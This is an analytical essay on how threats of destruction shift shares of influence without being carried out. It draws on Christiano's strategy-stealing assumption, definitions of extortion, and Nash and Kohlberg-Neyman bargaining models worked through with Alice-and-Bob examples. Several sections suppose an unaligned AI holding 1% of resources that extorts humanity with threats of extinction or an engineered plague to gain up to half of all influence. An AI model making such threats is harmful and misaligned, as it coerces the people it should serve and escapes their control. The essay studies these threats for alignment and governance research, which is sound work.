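# How threats of destruction transfer influence without being carried out

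## How a threat can shift shares when nothing is destroyed

People and organisations sometimes get what they want by threatening to destroy something that someone else values. Kidnappers do this with hostages, ransomware gangs (criminals who encrypt a victim's files and sell the key back) with data, and armed states with cities. If the target gives in, the hostage comes home, the files open again and the cities stay standing. But the party that made the threat now has more than before and the target has less, a transfer that counting only the damage would miss.

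Influence means the resources and powers a party can use to shape what happens later, such as money, land, computers, weapons, votes and allies. A party's share is its fraction of all influence, which can move differently from the absolute amount. For example, a country whose economy grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 4% gets richer but loses share. Execution means carrying out the threatened harm after the target has refused. A successful threat ends without execution, so the threats that move the most influence may cause the least destruction.

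### Why shares might be expected to hold steady

There is a serious argument that a large group has little to fear from a small one, whatever the small one does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI (AI systems with goals that people do not share) controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. He argues that humans can expect to end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

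The name comes from game theory and is a little misleading, because nobody has to spy on anyone. When a commenter worried that humans might fail to observe or understand a rival AI's plan, Christiano answered that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure the rival had used to find the plan. If one AI can get rich through clever investment, another can invest just as cleverly on behalf of humans.

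The 99% figure is based on a theorem Jessica Taylor proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action and player i receives a share sᵢ. No share is negative, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1 whatever the players do. Taylor also assumes the game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the actions people choose and not on who chooses them. Under these conditions, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation if it knows the outside players' strategy.

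The proof for k = 100 starts with a coalition that has 99 players for every one outside. The coalition divides into 99 groups, each as large as the outside group, and each group independently follows the outsiders' strategy. All 100 groups are then the same size and use the same strategy, so by symmetry each expects the same amount. The outsiders therefore expect 1/100 of the total, and the coalition expects the rest.

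Small groups have no such protection. Taylor describes a game in which players pick a number and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number out of 100, the outsiders' expected share is at most 1%, even if they make up nearly half the players. Majorities, in turn, have no stronger guarantee than the one in the theorem. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds cannot secure more than half.

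Christiano treats the assumption that the real world is a game of this kind as a plausible default, though he says he has no clean argument for it. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may not learn how to align AI at all. Readers who answered a poll attached to the post are more doubtful than he is. Twenty-three of them gave a probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Their answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. The respondents were few and chose to take part, and the poll doesn't separate doubts about threats from the ten or so other reasons for doubt.

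### How threats get around the argument

The important condition in Taylor's games is that the shares always add up to one, so players can fight over the prize but can't destroy it.

Christiano thinks the long-run future is roughly zero-sum because what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would gain only decades' worth of resources, which is little when astronomical events take millions of millennia. He concludes that present decisions mostly change how much weight different preferences get, though he adds in a parenthesis that they could also cause extinction. That exception matters for threats, because a party that can cause extinction can change how much there is to divide, and so can demand something in return for not doing so. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the failures Christiano lists by cause.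 He placed the threat to destroy value among those that arise because Taylor's argument needs a zero-sum game, whereas the real world isn't one and the outcome of the resulting bargaining is hard to predict.

Christiano's list of failures includes what he calls value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless everyone else agrees to an even split. If the others believe the threat, they agree, because they much prefer half of an intact world to 99% of a ruined one. The small group goes from 1% of the influence to 50% without harming anybody.

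The 99% cannot copy this strategy, and the assumption rests entirely on copying. If a bloc with 99% threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, it is asking for less than it already has. It could demand the last 1% instead, but then it risks its 99% to gain one more point. Dividing into 99 small groups, as in Taylor's proof, doesn't help either. Each group could make the same threat as the original minority, but a hundred groups cannot each have half. The strategy is valuable only to someone who starts with little, and only while few others are using it.

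Christiano is unsure how severe this problem is. That seems right to me, if he means it could be either more or less severe. The story doesn't require the figure to be 50%, and a different theory of bargaining could put it at 2% or 90%.

The other failure is human fragility, where the sizes of the groups matter less than what each depends on. An AI aligned with humans has to keep them alive, because they prefer it and because they need time to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (a stock example of a goal no human shares) has no need to keep them alive. It can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and humans cannot reply in kind because a plague doesn't harm machines. Christiano notes that the asymmetry could also run the other way, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure that humans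 might threaten. He also thinks that people could, at the extreme, go into cold storage until the danger had passed. Most would hate a world that made this necessary, and he thinks it almost certainly won't come to that.

In both cases the threatener has less to lose than the target if the threat is carried out. The extreme case is someone who would welcome the destruction. When the commenter Wei Dai suggested that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has a similar advantage.

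### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

Christiano replies that a majority doesn't need to match a minority's threats if it can stop the minority from making them. Governments already do this by arresting bombers, and nobody thinks they are at a disadvantage because they don't plant bombs themselves. In a summary posted under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah adds that a majority that coordinated to shut down unaligned AI systems could end up with more than its proportional share.

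How reassuring this is depends on whether the majority notices the danger and acts together before the minority can do the damage. Once the minority has a working weapon, trying to seize it could prompt the minority to use it, so the majority again has to weigh a demand against a catastrophe. The reply is also more convincing for a group with 1% than for one with 40%, which is too large for any police force to arrest.

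In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different moral views could reach a good future through trade, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that even in a very advanced society, it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable, or that all sides would agree to it. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she then spends on things he doesn't value at all.

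Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people who hold the correct moral view, whatever it turns out to be, may be less willing to threaten others. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. A restrained group is one that will not make destructive threats, even in reply to one. The strategy-stealing assumption does not protect such a group even where the assumption is true, because the group won't use the analogous strategy available to it.

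This is a conjecture, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into it deeply. Little has been published on the subject, partly because people who study threats worry that spreading the knowledge will lead to more threats.

### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Bob then pays or refuses, and if he refuses, Alice chooses whether to press the button. With money standing in for influence, the possible outcomes are as follows.

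| | Alice | Bob | Total | Shares (Alice/Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat, or if Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50/50 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 | 55/45 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 | 100/0 |

Bob's payment moves five percentage points from him to Alice and leaves the total unchanged. If Alice repeated the demand four more times and Bob paid each time, she would have $15,000 and he would have $5,000, a 75/25 split. She would never have pressed the button, and all $20,000 would still exist. A group could lose most of what it has in the same way, without any threat being carried out.

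The last row shows why share and amount must be kept separate. Execution gives Alice the largest possible share, since she holds everything that is left, but it also leaves her $500 poorer than if she had never spoken to Bob. If she cared only about her share, she would press the button at once without making a demand. She uses the threat to get money because she cares about how much she has, and for the same reason she would rather not carry it out. Some real parties do want their rivals to have less, which makes them harder to bargain with than Alice.

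Bob could have a button too. In Baumann's version, it destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, which makes the threat much less attractive. Bob's protection comes entirely from his willingness to retaliate. If he is a restrained party and Alice knows it, she can plan as though his button didn't exist.

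Suppose that Bob won't threaten back. Baumann chose $1,000 as Alice's demand, but nothing so far explains why she shouldn't ask for $5,000, or even $9,999, which would still leave Bob a dollar better off than if she carried out the threat. It is also unclear when Bob should believe her, since pressing the button after he refuses costs her $500 and gains her nothing. And if Bob makes it known before she says anything that he will never pay, she might leave him alone or she might press the button anyway.

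## What counts as extortion

Extortion means demanding a concession in return for not causing harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. Alice's demand for $1,000 is extortion because pressing the button would gain her nothing in itself. If she demanded nothing, or had another reason to press the button, it would not be extortion, and Bob might have good reason to respond differently.

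If Alice emptied Bob's safe herself, she would be robbing him. She wouldn't need his agreement, so a promise never to pay wouldn't protect him. A mugger who says "your money or your life" is closer to an extortionist, whatever the criminal law calls him, because he asks his victim to choose. But refusing may not change whether the victim loses the money. Scott Anderson's entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bouncer who can remove a customer from a bar whether she likes it or not. If he threatens to do so and she walks out, she leaves no more voluntarily than if he had carried her. Similarly, a victim can't keep his wallet by refusing if the mugger can just as easily take it from his corpse.

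### Deterrence, compellence and brinkmanship

Deterrence means threatening harm to stop another party from acting, rather than to obtain something from it. Compellence, a word coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, means threatening harm to make another party act. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that a deterrer can set up a tripwire and wait, as the United States did by stationing troops in Western Europe, but a compeller needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall until the demand no longer matters.

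Extortion is only one kind of compellence. One of Slantchev's examples of compellence is a demand that North Korea give up its nuclear programme, backed by a threat of limited strikes on its power plants. The strikes would presumably set the programme back, so a government that feared the programme would have some reason to launch them even if it expected no concession.

Deterrence is harder to separate from extortion, because Alice could say that she is only deterring Bob from keeping his $1,000. Deterrers, like extortionists, also threaten to do things they would otherwise have no reason to do, such as nuclear retaliation. The difference is what the threatener stands to gain. If Bob says "press your button and I'll press mine", he is trying to keep the $10,000 he would have had if Alice had left him alone, while Alice is trying to get $11,000. This test works less well when two states claim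 the same island, since each will say it only wants the other to leave it alone.

Brinkmanship usually means deliberately raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants, in the hope that the other side backs down first. People can use this kind of threat to deter or to extort. An online essay, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, uses the word more narrowly, for threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. The essay distinguishes this from extortion by the "default point", which is what happens if the parties make no agreement. A shopkeeper facing the mafia would have been fine if the mafia had never come in, whereas would-be business partners who can't agree mostly lose the partnership.

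### Worse off than what?

A threat, unlike an offer, makes the target worse off for refusing than it would otherwise be, but it is hard to define "otherwise". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, threats and offers have the same logical form: one party will act if and only if another acts first. A robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life", but the drug company might be offering a drug that would save the buyer's life.

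Anderson distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, her situation without the proposal. If a woman refuses a robber, she gets hurt, and people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, so he is threatening her. If she refuses a travel agent, she gets no holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so he is making an offer.

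Most modern discussion of coercion begins with the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces his analysis to six conditions. In the button case, Alice coerces Bob into giving up his $1,000 if she wants to stop him keeping it, makes a claim to him, and indicates by that claim that she will do something that makes keeping the money less attractive than paying. Bob must also believe her, pay, and do so partly to make her less likely to act.

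On this account, a threat is coercion only if it succeeds, so Alice does not coerce Bob if he refuses and she then destroys everything he has. That definition may suit philosophers who want to know whether people are responsible for what they do under pressure. But Bob has to decide what kind of demand he faces before he answers it, so it makes more sense here to count the demand as extortion whether or not it succeeds.

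Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

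The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should always matter. Anderson replies that this would count far too many proposals as coercion. Customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Anderson finds a moral baseline more plausible and singles out Alan Wertheimer's version. In that version, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often because the proposer would violate his rights.

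Harry Frankfurt suggested comparing instead with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls this the subtraction baseline. It gives these results in simple cases:

| Proposal | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline | Subtraction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber demands money | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| A slave owner offers to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Threat |
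| A baker raises the price of bread | Threat | Offer, if he may set his own prices | Offer |
| A passer-by names a price for saving a drowning man | Depends on whether people there usually help | Threat, if he has a duty to help | Offer |

The predicted baseline is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to resist extortion, because the more regularly a person does harm, the more generous he looks when he offers to stop. The moral baseline avoids that problem but requires the parties to agree about rights. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals and doesn't think this matters, so she can claim she has every right to do it.

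The subtraction baseline needs no such agreement, and it gives the right answer about the slave owner. Its weakness is that it judges the passer-by too leniently. Frankfurt himself makes an exception where the recipient badly needs what the other party is withholding, cannot get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price. But deciding which prices are unfair raises the same moral disagreement.

### Harms done for the sake of the payment

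Nozick returned to the subject in a 1974 book and asked which exchanges are unproductive. Igor Wysocki (2024) sets out Nozick's two conditions in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*. First, the buyer gains nothing he wouldn't have had if the seller didn't exist or had nothing to do with him. Second, the buyer is buying relief from something that "would not threaten if not for the possibility of an exchange". Together, these conditions come very close to the definition of extortion above.

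Nozick thought these conditions justified banning an exchange, whereas Wysocki thinks only fraud does. Bob can use the conditions whoever is right about the law, because they identify the payments that nobody would ask for if everybody knew such payments were impossible.

The condition about motive also separates threats from warnings. A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), considers an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers elect a union. He is making a threat if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to frighten them, and giving a warning if he would rather close and says so only to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who really would close but announces it to influence the vote. But he isn't using the closure itself as leverage, and the workers can't make it less likely by showing that such announcements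 don't influence them.

### Six hard cases

A union says its members will stop work unless the factory owner raises their wages. The strike would hurt him and the workers would lose pay, so their only reason to strike is to get something out of him. But if they had never dealt with him, he wouldn't have had their labour at all, so they are withholding a benefit, which is hard bargaining and not extortion. The owner might object that he expected them on Monday, or that they signed a contract, and the contract could make the strike wrong on a moral baseline. If they also threaten to smash his machines, that threat is extortion on any of the three baselines.

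A government might threaten to put a tariff on a neighbour's exports unless the neighbour gives it fishing rights. This is much like a strike, since the neighbour could sell nothing there if the country didn't exist. It is less like a strike if the neighbour built its factories because a treaty promised low tariffs, since it would otherwise have invested differently. Motive also matters, because a government that wants the tariff anyway, to protect its own steelmakers, is offering to trade away something it values. Slantchev notes that many countries also have procedures that automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports, and these are closer to deterrence.

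A protection racket can extort a shop owner even when it provides real protection. Suppose thieves cost a shop $300 a month. A gang offers to keep them away for $500 a month and threatens to burn the shop down if the owner refuses. He would have paid a guard up to $300, so the threat of fire accounts for at least $200 of the fee. If the gang charged only $200, he would be $100 better off than if the gang had never existed, but he still couldn't safely refuse. Philosophers call such mixtures of threat and offer "throffers", and Anderson's method classes them as threats because refusing leaves the owner worse off than normal.

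The gang may also argue that if it left, a greedier gang would move in. Nozick raised a similar worry about a blackmailer whose victim might otherwise have met one who demanded more money. Wysocki answers that we should compare the victim's situation with one in which the actual blackmailer is absent and everything else is the same.

A state that fines or imprisons people who don't pay their taxes resembles a gang running a protection racket. It sets the penalty in order to collect the money, and it gives the taxpayer some protection in return. It is also hard to say what the taxpayer would have without the state, since property itself seems to depend on laws that threaten thieves with prison. Most taxes differ from a racket because the state has a right to levy them, which is a moral claim. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* explains that some philosophers call state threats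 coercive without implying that they are wrong. A group that resolves never to pay extortion should probably exempt lawful taxes explicitly instead of relying on its definition of extortion to exclude them.

**A polluter who asks for money to stop.** A steelworks produces smoke that costs its neighbours $5,000 a year, and a filter would cost $2,000. If the neighbours pay the steelworks $3,000 to install the filter, they gain $2,000 and the steelworks gains $1,000. They would be better off still if the steelworks didn't exist, but the smoke is a by-product of making steel, so asking for the money isn't extortion. It may still be unjust. In the same 1974 book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that those who benefit from pollution should compensate its victims, so an airport might pay to soundproof nearby houses. If the steelworks switched to dirtier coal to charge more for stopping,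 demanding money to stop the extra smoke would be extortion.

Gorr's account is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, if Jones disapproves of his neighbour Smith watching television and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, Gorr would count the offer as coercive. That seems too strict, unless Smith started watching television because he knew Jones would pay.

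Suppose a state builds a weapon it has no use for and asks its neighbours for money to dismantle it. The neighbours would be paying to remove a danger that exists only because the state hoped they would pay, which is almost exactly Nozick's condition about motive. Dismantling the weapon looks like a favour when compared with the situation after it was built, but the comparison has to start before the state took its first step in the hope of payment.

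Motives are rarely this clear. The state may also have wanted the weapon for its own defence, in which case it falls somewhere between the examples of Alice and the steelworks. It helps to ask whether the state would have built the weapon if it had known nobody would give in, though its neighbours can usually only guess.

### Extortion by paying someone else

*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an extortioner demands a fee, c₁, from one player. If that player declines, the extortioner will give a second player a reward, c₂, whenever the second player chooses a particular action. The second player wouldn't normally choose this action, and it leaves the first player worse off. The extortioner never threatens to punish anyone or destroy anything.

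Suppose Carol is about to open a shop near Bob's. She would earn $3,000 a month selling different goods from his and $2,800 selling the same ones. Bob would earn $5,000 in the first case and $3,000 in the second. Left alone, Carol would sell different goods. Alice now tells Bob that unless he pays her $1,000 a month, she will pay Carol $300 a month to sell the same goods as he does. Carol would then earn $3,100 by copying him, so she would do it, and Bob would lose $2,000. He does better to pay Alice. She could ask for anything up to $2,000, and any reward above $200 would be enough to change Carol's mind.

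Alice has to pay Carol only if Bob refuses to pay. She gains nothing by paying Carol at that point, so the scheme works only if she has committed to paying in advance. Ramírez and colleagues assume that she has. They also assume that the original game has a single stable outcome, so that everyone knows what the reward would change.

They call the scheme non-coercive because it relies on a reward rather than a punishment, though they accept that the promise works as a threat when it leaves the extorted player worse off. The label "non-coercive" is easy to defend on a moral baseline, since Bob has no right to a town without competitors and Alice may give her money to whomever she likes. On the subtraction baseline, Alice is extorting Bob, because he would be $2,000 better off if she had never appeared and she has no other reason to pay Carol.

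If Alice opened a competing shop herself because it was profitable, and offered to close it for a fee, her case would be more like that of the steelworks. A rule against paying extortion therefore can't rely only on identifying punishments.

### How a bad definition costs money

Suppose Bob announces that he won't give in to threats, and defines a threat as any proposal that would make him worse off than he predicts he will be. Alice can get around this by putting her button on a timer. On Monday she sets it to destroy everything he owns on Friday, and on Wednesday she offers to switch it off for $1,000. Bob now predicts that he will lose everything, so by his definition her offer is a rescue rather than a threat. Slantchev similarly recommends that a state that wants to compel another should first make the status quo unpleasant enough that relief from it counts as a reward.

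Bob can block this by asking how he would have fared if Alice had never intervened. But she could then give herself a reason to harm him. Suppose she places a bet that pays her $600 if Bob is ruined. Pressing the button costs $500, so she would gain $100 by pressing it and could truthfully say that she would do so even if he had nothing to give her. Bob would then have to ask why she placed the bet. Making the definition depend on motive gives threateners a reason to disguise theirs, but ignoring motive would stop the neighbours from buying a filter for the steelworks.

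Defining extortion too broadly also leads to losses. Suppose a part is worth $3,000 to Bob, and Alice raises its price from $2,000 to $2,500. If Bob mistakes the increase for extortion and refuses to buy, he gives up a $500 gain each time.

Even careful thinkers disagree about where the line falls. In the comments on *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a reader asked about a Walmart-sized shop chain that buys only from suppliers who accept very low prices. Its author called this extortion, because a small supplier with a single possible buyer must sell to it or close. The reader answered that refusing a supplier doesn't hurt the chain if it can find another one. The author then imagined the chain turning down a supplier at $10.50, even though finding another would cost at least $11, to build a reputation with the rest. On the subtraction baseline, the answer also depends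 on how much to subtract. If the chain had never approached this supplier, the supplier might have gone out of business anyway, but if the chain had never existed, the supplier might still have a dozen smaller shops to sell to.

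## How much a threat can extract

The definition of extortion doesn't specify how much Alice can demand. As Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, her threat has the same payoff structure as a trade. Both parties do better if they agree, but they have to decide how to split the gain. Theories of bargaining differ on the split, from Alice getting nothing to her getting nearly all of Bob's money.

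### The disagreement point

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose Alice and Bob could earn $6,000 by running a market stall together, while working alone Alice would earn $2,000 and Bob $1,000. Their earnings alone are the disagreement point, and by agreeing they gain an extra $3,000 in total.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out how two such people might settle. He wanted a rule that treats the parties alike if their positions are alike, and that picks a settlement neither can improve on without making the other worse off. The result also shouldn't depend on the scale on which either party measures satisfaction, or change if somebody rules out an option they weren't going to choose. The only rule that meets all these requirements picks the settlement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement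 point. If both value every dollar equally and can pay each other freely, this means splitting the gain in half. Alice gets $3,500 from the stall and Bob gets $2,500, so each is $1,500 better off than alone.

If Bob could earn nothing on his own, the same rule would give him only $2,000 from the stall. Alice would therefore profit from destroying his ability to earn on his own, even though the stall would earn no more.

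### Choosing a harm to bargain with

Three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. In the first stage of his model, each party declares what it will do if talks fail. These two threats fix the disagreement point, and in the second stage the parties bargain from there. Nash assumed that the parties can enforce any agreement they reach and must carry out their threats if they reach none.

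With transferable money, the result is a short formula. Let S be the largest total the parties can have between them, and suppose their threats would leave Alice with a and Bob with b. Agreeing gains them S − a − b, and each takes half of that:

- Alice gets a + (S − a − b)/2 = (S + a − b)/2
- Bob gets b + (S − a − b)/2 = (S − a + b)/2

Since nobody can change S, only the difference a − b matters. Alice wants a threat that makes it as large as possible and Bob wants one that makes it as small as possible, so their choice of threats is a zero-sum game. If both choose as well as they can and the resulting difference is d, Alice ends up with (S + d)/2 and Bob with (S − d)/2. A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, provided it would hurt the other person more.

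Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example where this advantage is easy to miss. One player picks the top or bottom row and the other picks the left or right column, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 and 1 | −1 and −2 |
| Bottom | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |

The largest total in the game is 3. If the row player picks the top row, she finishes exactly 1 ahead whatever the other player does, so d = 1 and the formula gives her 2 and him 1. A split based only on what each player can guarantee, which is 0 for both, would give them 1.5 each.

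### What Alice's button is worth

Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them. If Alice threatens to press the button, the disagreement point is $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob, so d = $9,500. She ends up with (20,000 + 9,500)/2 = $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. This result and the other figures for Alice and Bob are new calculations from Nash's formula.

Bob pays $4,750, which reduces his share of the total from 50% to about 26%. The payment is half the difference between the harm he would suffer and the cost to Alice of inflicting it. If pressing the button were free, she would get $5,000, and if it cost her $10,000, she would get nothing.

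Suppose Bob has an identical button. If only one of them presses, that person finishes $9,500 ahead of the other. If both press or neither does, they finish even. Each improves their relative position by pressing, whatever the other does, so both threaten to press. Then d = 0 and each keeps $10,000.

If Bob has the button but Alice knows he will never use it, d is $9,500 again and he ends up with $5,250. His restraint costs him $4,750, although nobody presses a button in either case.

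A weak button helps Bob much less. The button in Baumann's version costs Alice $2,000 and Bob $1,000. If both carry out their threats, Alice has $7,500 left and Bob, who has already lost everything, owes $1,000. The difference is $8,500, so Alice gets $14,250 and Bob gets $5,750, only $500 more than he would get without the button. In Nash's model, Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat whatever it costs her, so the extra expense matters only through its effect on the difference.

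### One per cent against ninety-nine

The same formula applies to Christiano's example, in which a group with 1% of all influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Suppose more generally that the minority can destroy a fraction f of everything, its own part included. Executing the threat would leave the minority with 1 × (1 − f) and the majority with 99 × (1 − f), so the minority would be 98 × (1 − f) points behind. By the formula, it receives

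(100 − 98 × (1 − f))/2 = 1 + 49f per cent.

If the minority could destroy everything (f = 1), it would get half. Christiano's example has the same even split, but he doesn't derive it. If the minority could destroy half of everything, it would get 25.5%, and if it could destroy a tenth, it would get 5.9%. Even a group that could destroy 2% of the world would almost double its share.

The majority does best not to make the same threat, because carrying it out would shrink its lead from 98 points to 98 × (1 − f), and a larger threat would weaken its position more. In general, threatening to destroy everything in equal proportion helps whoever has less than half. A group with 40%, for example, could use such a threat to reach 50%.

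Kohlberg and Neyman make the same point with a smaller game. One player chooses between two outcomes. The first is worth 3 to each player, and the second is worth 0 to her and 1 to the other player. An older method by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which compares what each player can secure alone, gives her 4 and him 2. Kohlberg and Neyman object that her threat to choose the second outcome isn't credible, because she would lose 3 by carrying it out and he would lose only 2. Their method gives each player 3.

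The majority would gain little from a more selective threat, such as destroying only what the minority has, because the minority has only one point to lose. If the majority could do this without losing anything itself, the minority would receive (0.5 + 49.5f)%. With f = 0.1, that is 5.45% instead of 5.9%, and with f = 1 it is still 50%. The minority does only slightly better with a weapon that spares its own resources, such as the engineered plague that harms people but not machines. If the plague would destroy everything the majority has, the minority gets 50.5%.

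### More than two parties

Nash's model has two parties, but a majority of 99% usually consists of many people who might not stick together. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the formula to any number of players. For each possible group of players, they imagine a contest between the group and everyone else, in which each side tries to finish as far ahead of the other as it can. The result is a number d for that group. To value a player's position, they average d over all groups of a given size that include the player, do this for each size from one player to all n of them, and average the n results.

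This is the only method that satisfies five conditions at once. The players share out the largest total available, and interchangeable players receive the same amount. A player who affects nobody and has nothing at stake receives nothing. If the players are involved in two unrelated games, each receives the sum of what they would get from the two separately. If no group can effectively threaten the rest, everyone receives an equal amount. The last condition is the most open to dispute, because it leaves threats as the only reason for unequal treatment.

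Kohlberg and Neyman give the example of a municipal employee who can hold up building permits. If a large number of people can produce something only with one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25% of the output. If two regulators must both approve, they get 42% between them, and as the number of required approvals grows, almost everything goes to the regulators. If either of two regulators can approve, they get only a twelfth between them, because the producers can play one off against the other.

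Penalties reduce these sums quickly. If a regulator expects a penalty worth a fraction c of the lost output for refusing approval without good reason, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty worth half the lost output would cut the regulator's 25% to about 6%.

Baumann asks what would happen if Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob, and concludes that it probably depends on the details. Under Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, Alice would take $250 from each person and end up with $12,500. Her total gain of $2,500 is less than the $4,750 she would get from Bob alone, because the formula includes cases in which some of the ten have sided with her and pressing the button would destroy her allies' money. If she had ten separate buttons that cost $50 each, she could spare her allies, and she would get $475 from each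 person, for a total of $4,750.

Destroying the world is an indiscriminate threat. A minority that can destroy everything gets 50% if Christiano's majority is a single bloc, but 25.5% if the majority consists of 99 separate parties with 1% each. This doesn't show that a majority should break itself up, because the formula assumes that any group that forms will work together perfectly, and 99 separate parties may find that hard. The bloc does worse partly because the formula gives it only one claim to the gains from agreement, however many people belong to it.

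*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends Kohlberg and Neyman's approach to games with many stages, in which what the players do now affects the situation they face later.

### Other answers for the same button

Nash's formula splits the gain from agreement evenly, but Alice might get less or more than half of it. If she hasn't committed to pressing the button, Bob can reason that she won't pay $500 to press it after he has refused, so he refuses and she gets nothing. But she might be able to commit to a single demand and then refuse to discuss it. Bob is better off paying any sum below $10,000, so she can take nearly all of the gain.

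| Model | Bob pays | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cannot commit to pressing | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Nash's division, and Bob makes no threat | $4,750 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
| Alice commits to one final demand | up to $9,999 | $19,999 | $1 |

The harm is the same in all three rows. The results differ because of who can commit to what, so a weapon's destructiveness sets only an upper limit on what its owner could extract. Nash's division is a reasonable reference point when the threat is fully credible and neither party is better placed to make a final offer, but I would not treat it as a forecast.

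Some experimental evidence supports the idea that strength affects the terms of a settlement even when nobody fights. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) had people bargain knowing that failure would lead to a conflict in which one side might be stronger. When the players chose their own demands, the divisions they agreed on reflected their unequal strengths. But they also fought more often when the imbalance was greater, whereas in Nash's model they would always settle. When a mediator proposed the division instead, the balance of power did not affect how often they fought.

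### Rules that give threats less weight

Under Nash's formula, every extra dollar of harm that Alice can threaten at no cost to herself gains her 50 cents, even if she never carries out the threat. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* that this encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other just to use in negotiations.

Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options can never leave a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she could steer, the opponent would start demanding that she swerve sometimes, so someone who can steer need not get as much as someone who can't. Similarly, Bob might be willing to pay a person whom nature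 had forced to press the button unless he paid, but not Alice, who can choose not to press it.

Diffractor suggests a different disagreement point, at which each party does what is best for it given what the other is doing. Alice's best action if talks fail is to leave the button alone, so the disagreement point is $10,000 each and her threat gains her nothing. Diffractor presents this as a possible way forward, not a solution, because several disagreement points may qualify and it isn't clear how to choose between them or include more than two parties.

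A commenter on the post adds that parties would have a reason to change their own preferences before the talks began. Alice's bet on Bob's ruin has a similar effect. It makes pressing the button her best action, so the disagreement point becomes $10,100 for her and nothing for Bob. Ignoring what she paid for the bet, she would get $15,050 under Diffractor's rule, more than Nash's formula gave her without the bet.

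Ray and Vohra (2024) treat threats by groups within a larger bargain as limits on the settlement instead of subtracting them from what people receive. Such a limit changes the settlement only if the group would otherwise get less than it could enforce. Applied loosely to Alice, the idea implies that her threat would gain her nothing, because she already has more than the $9,500 she would have after pressing the button.

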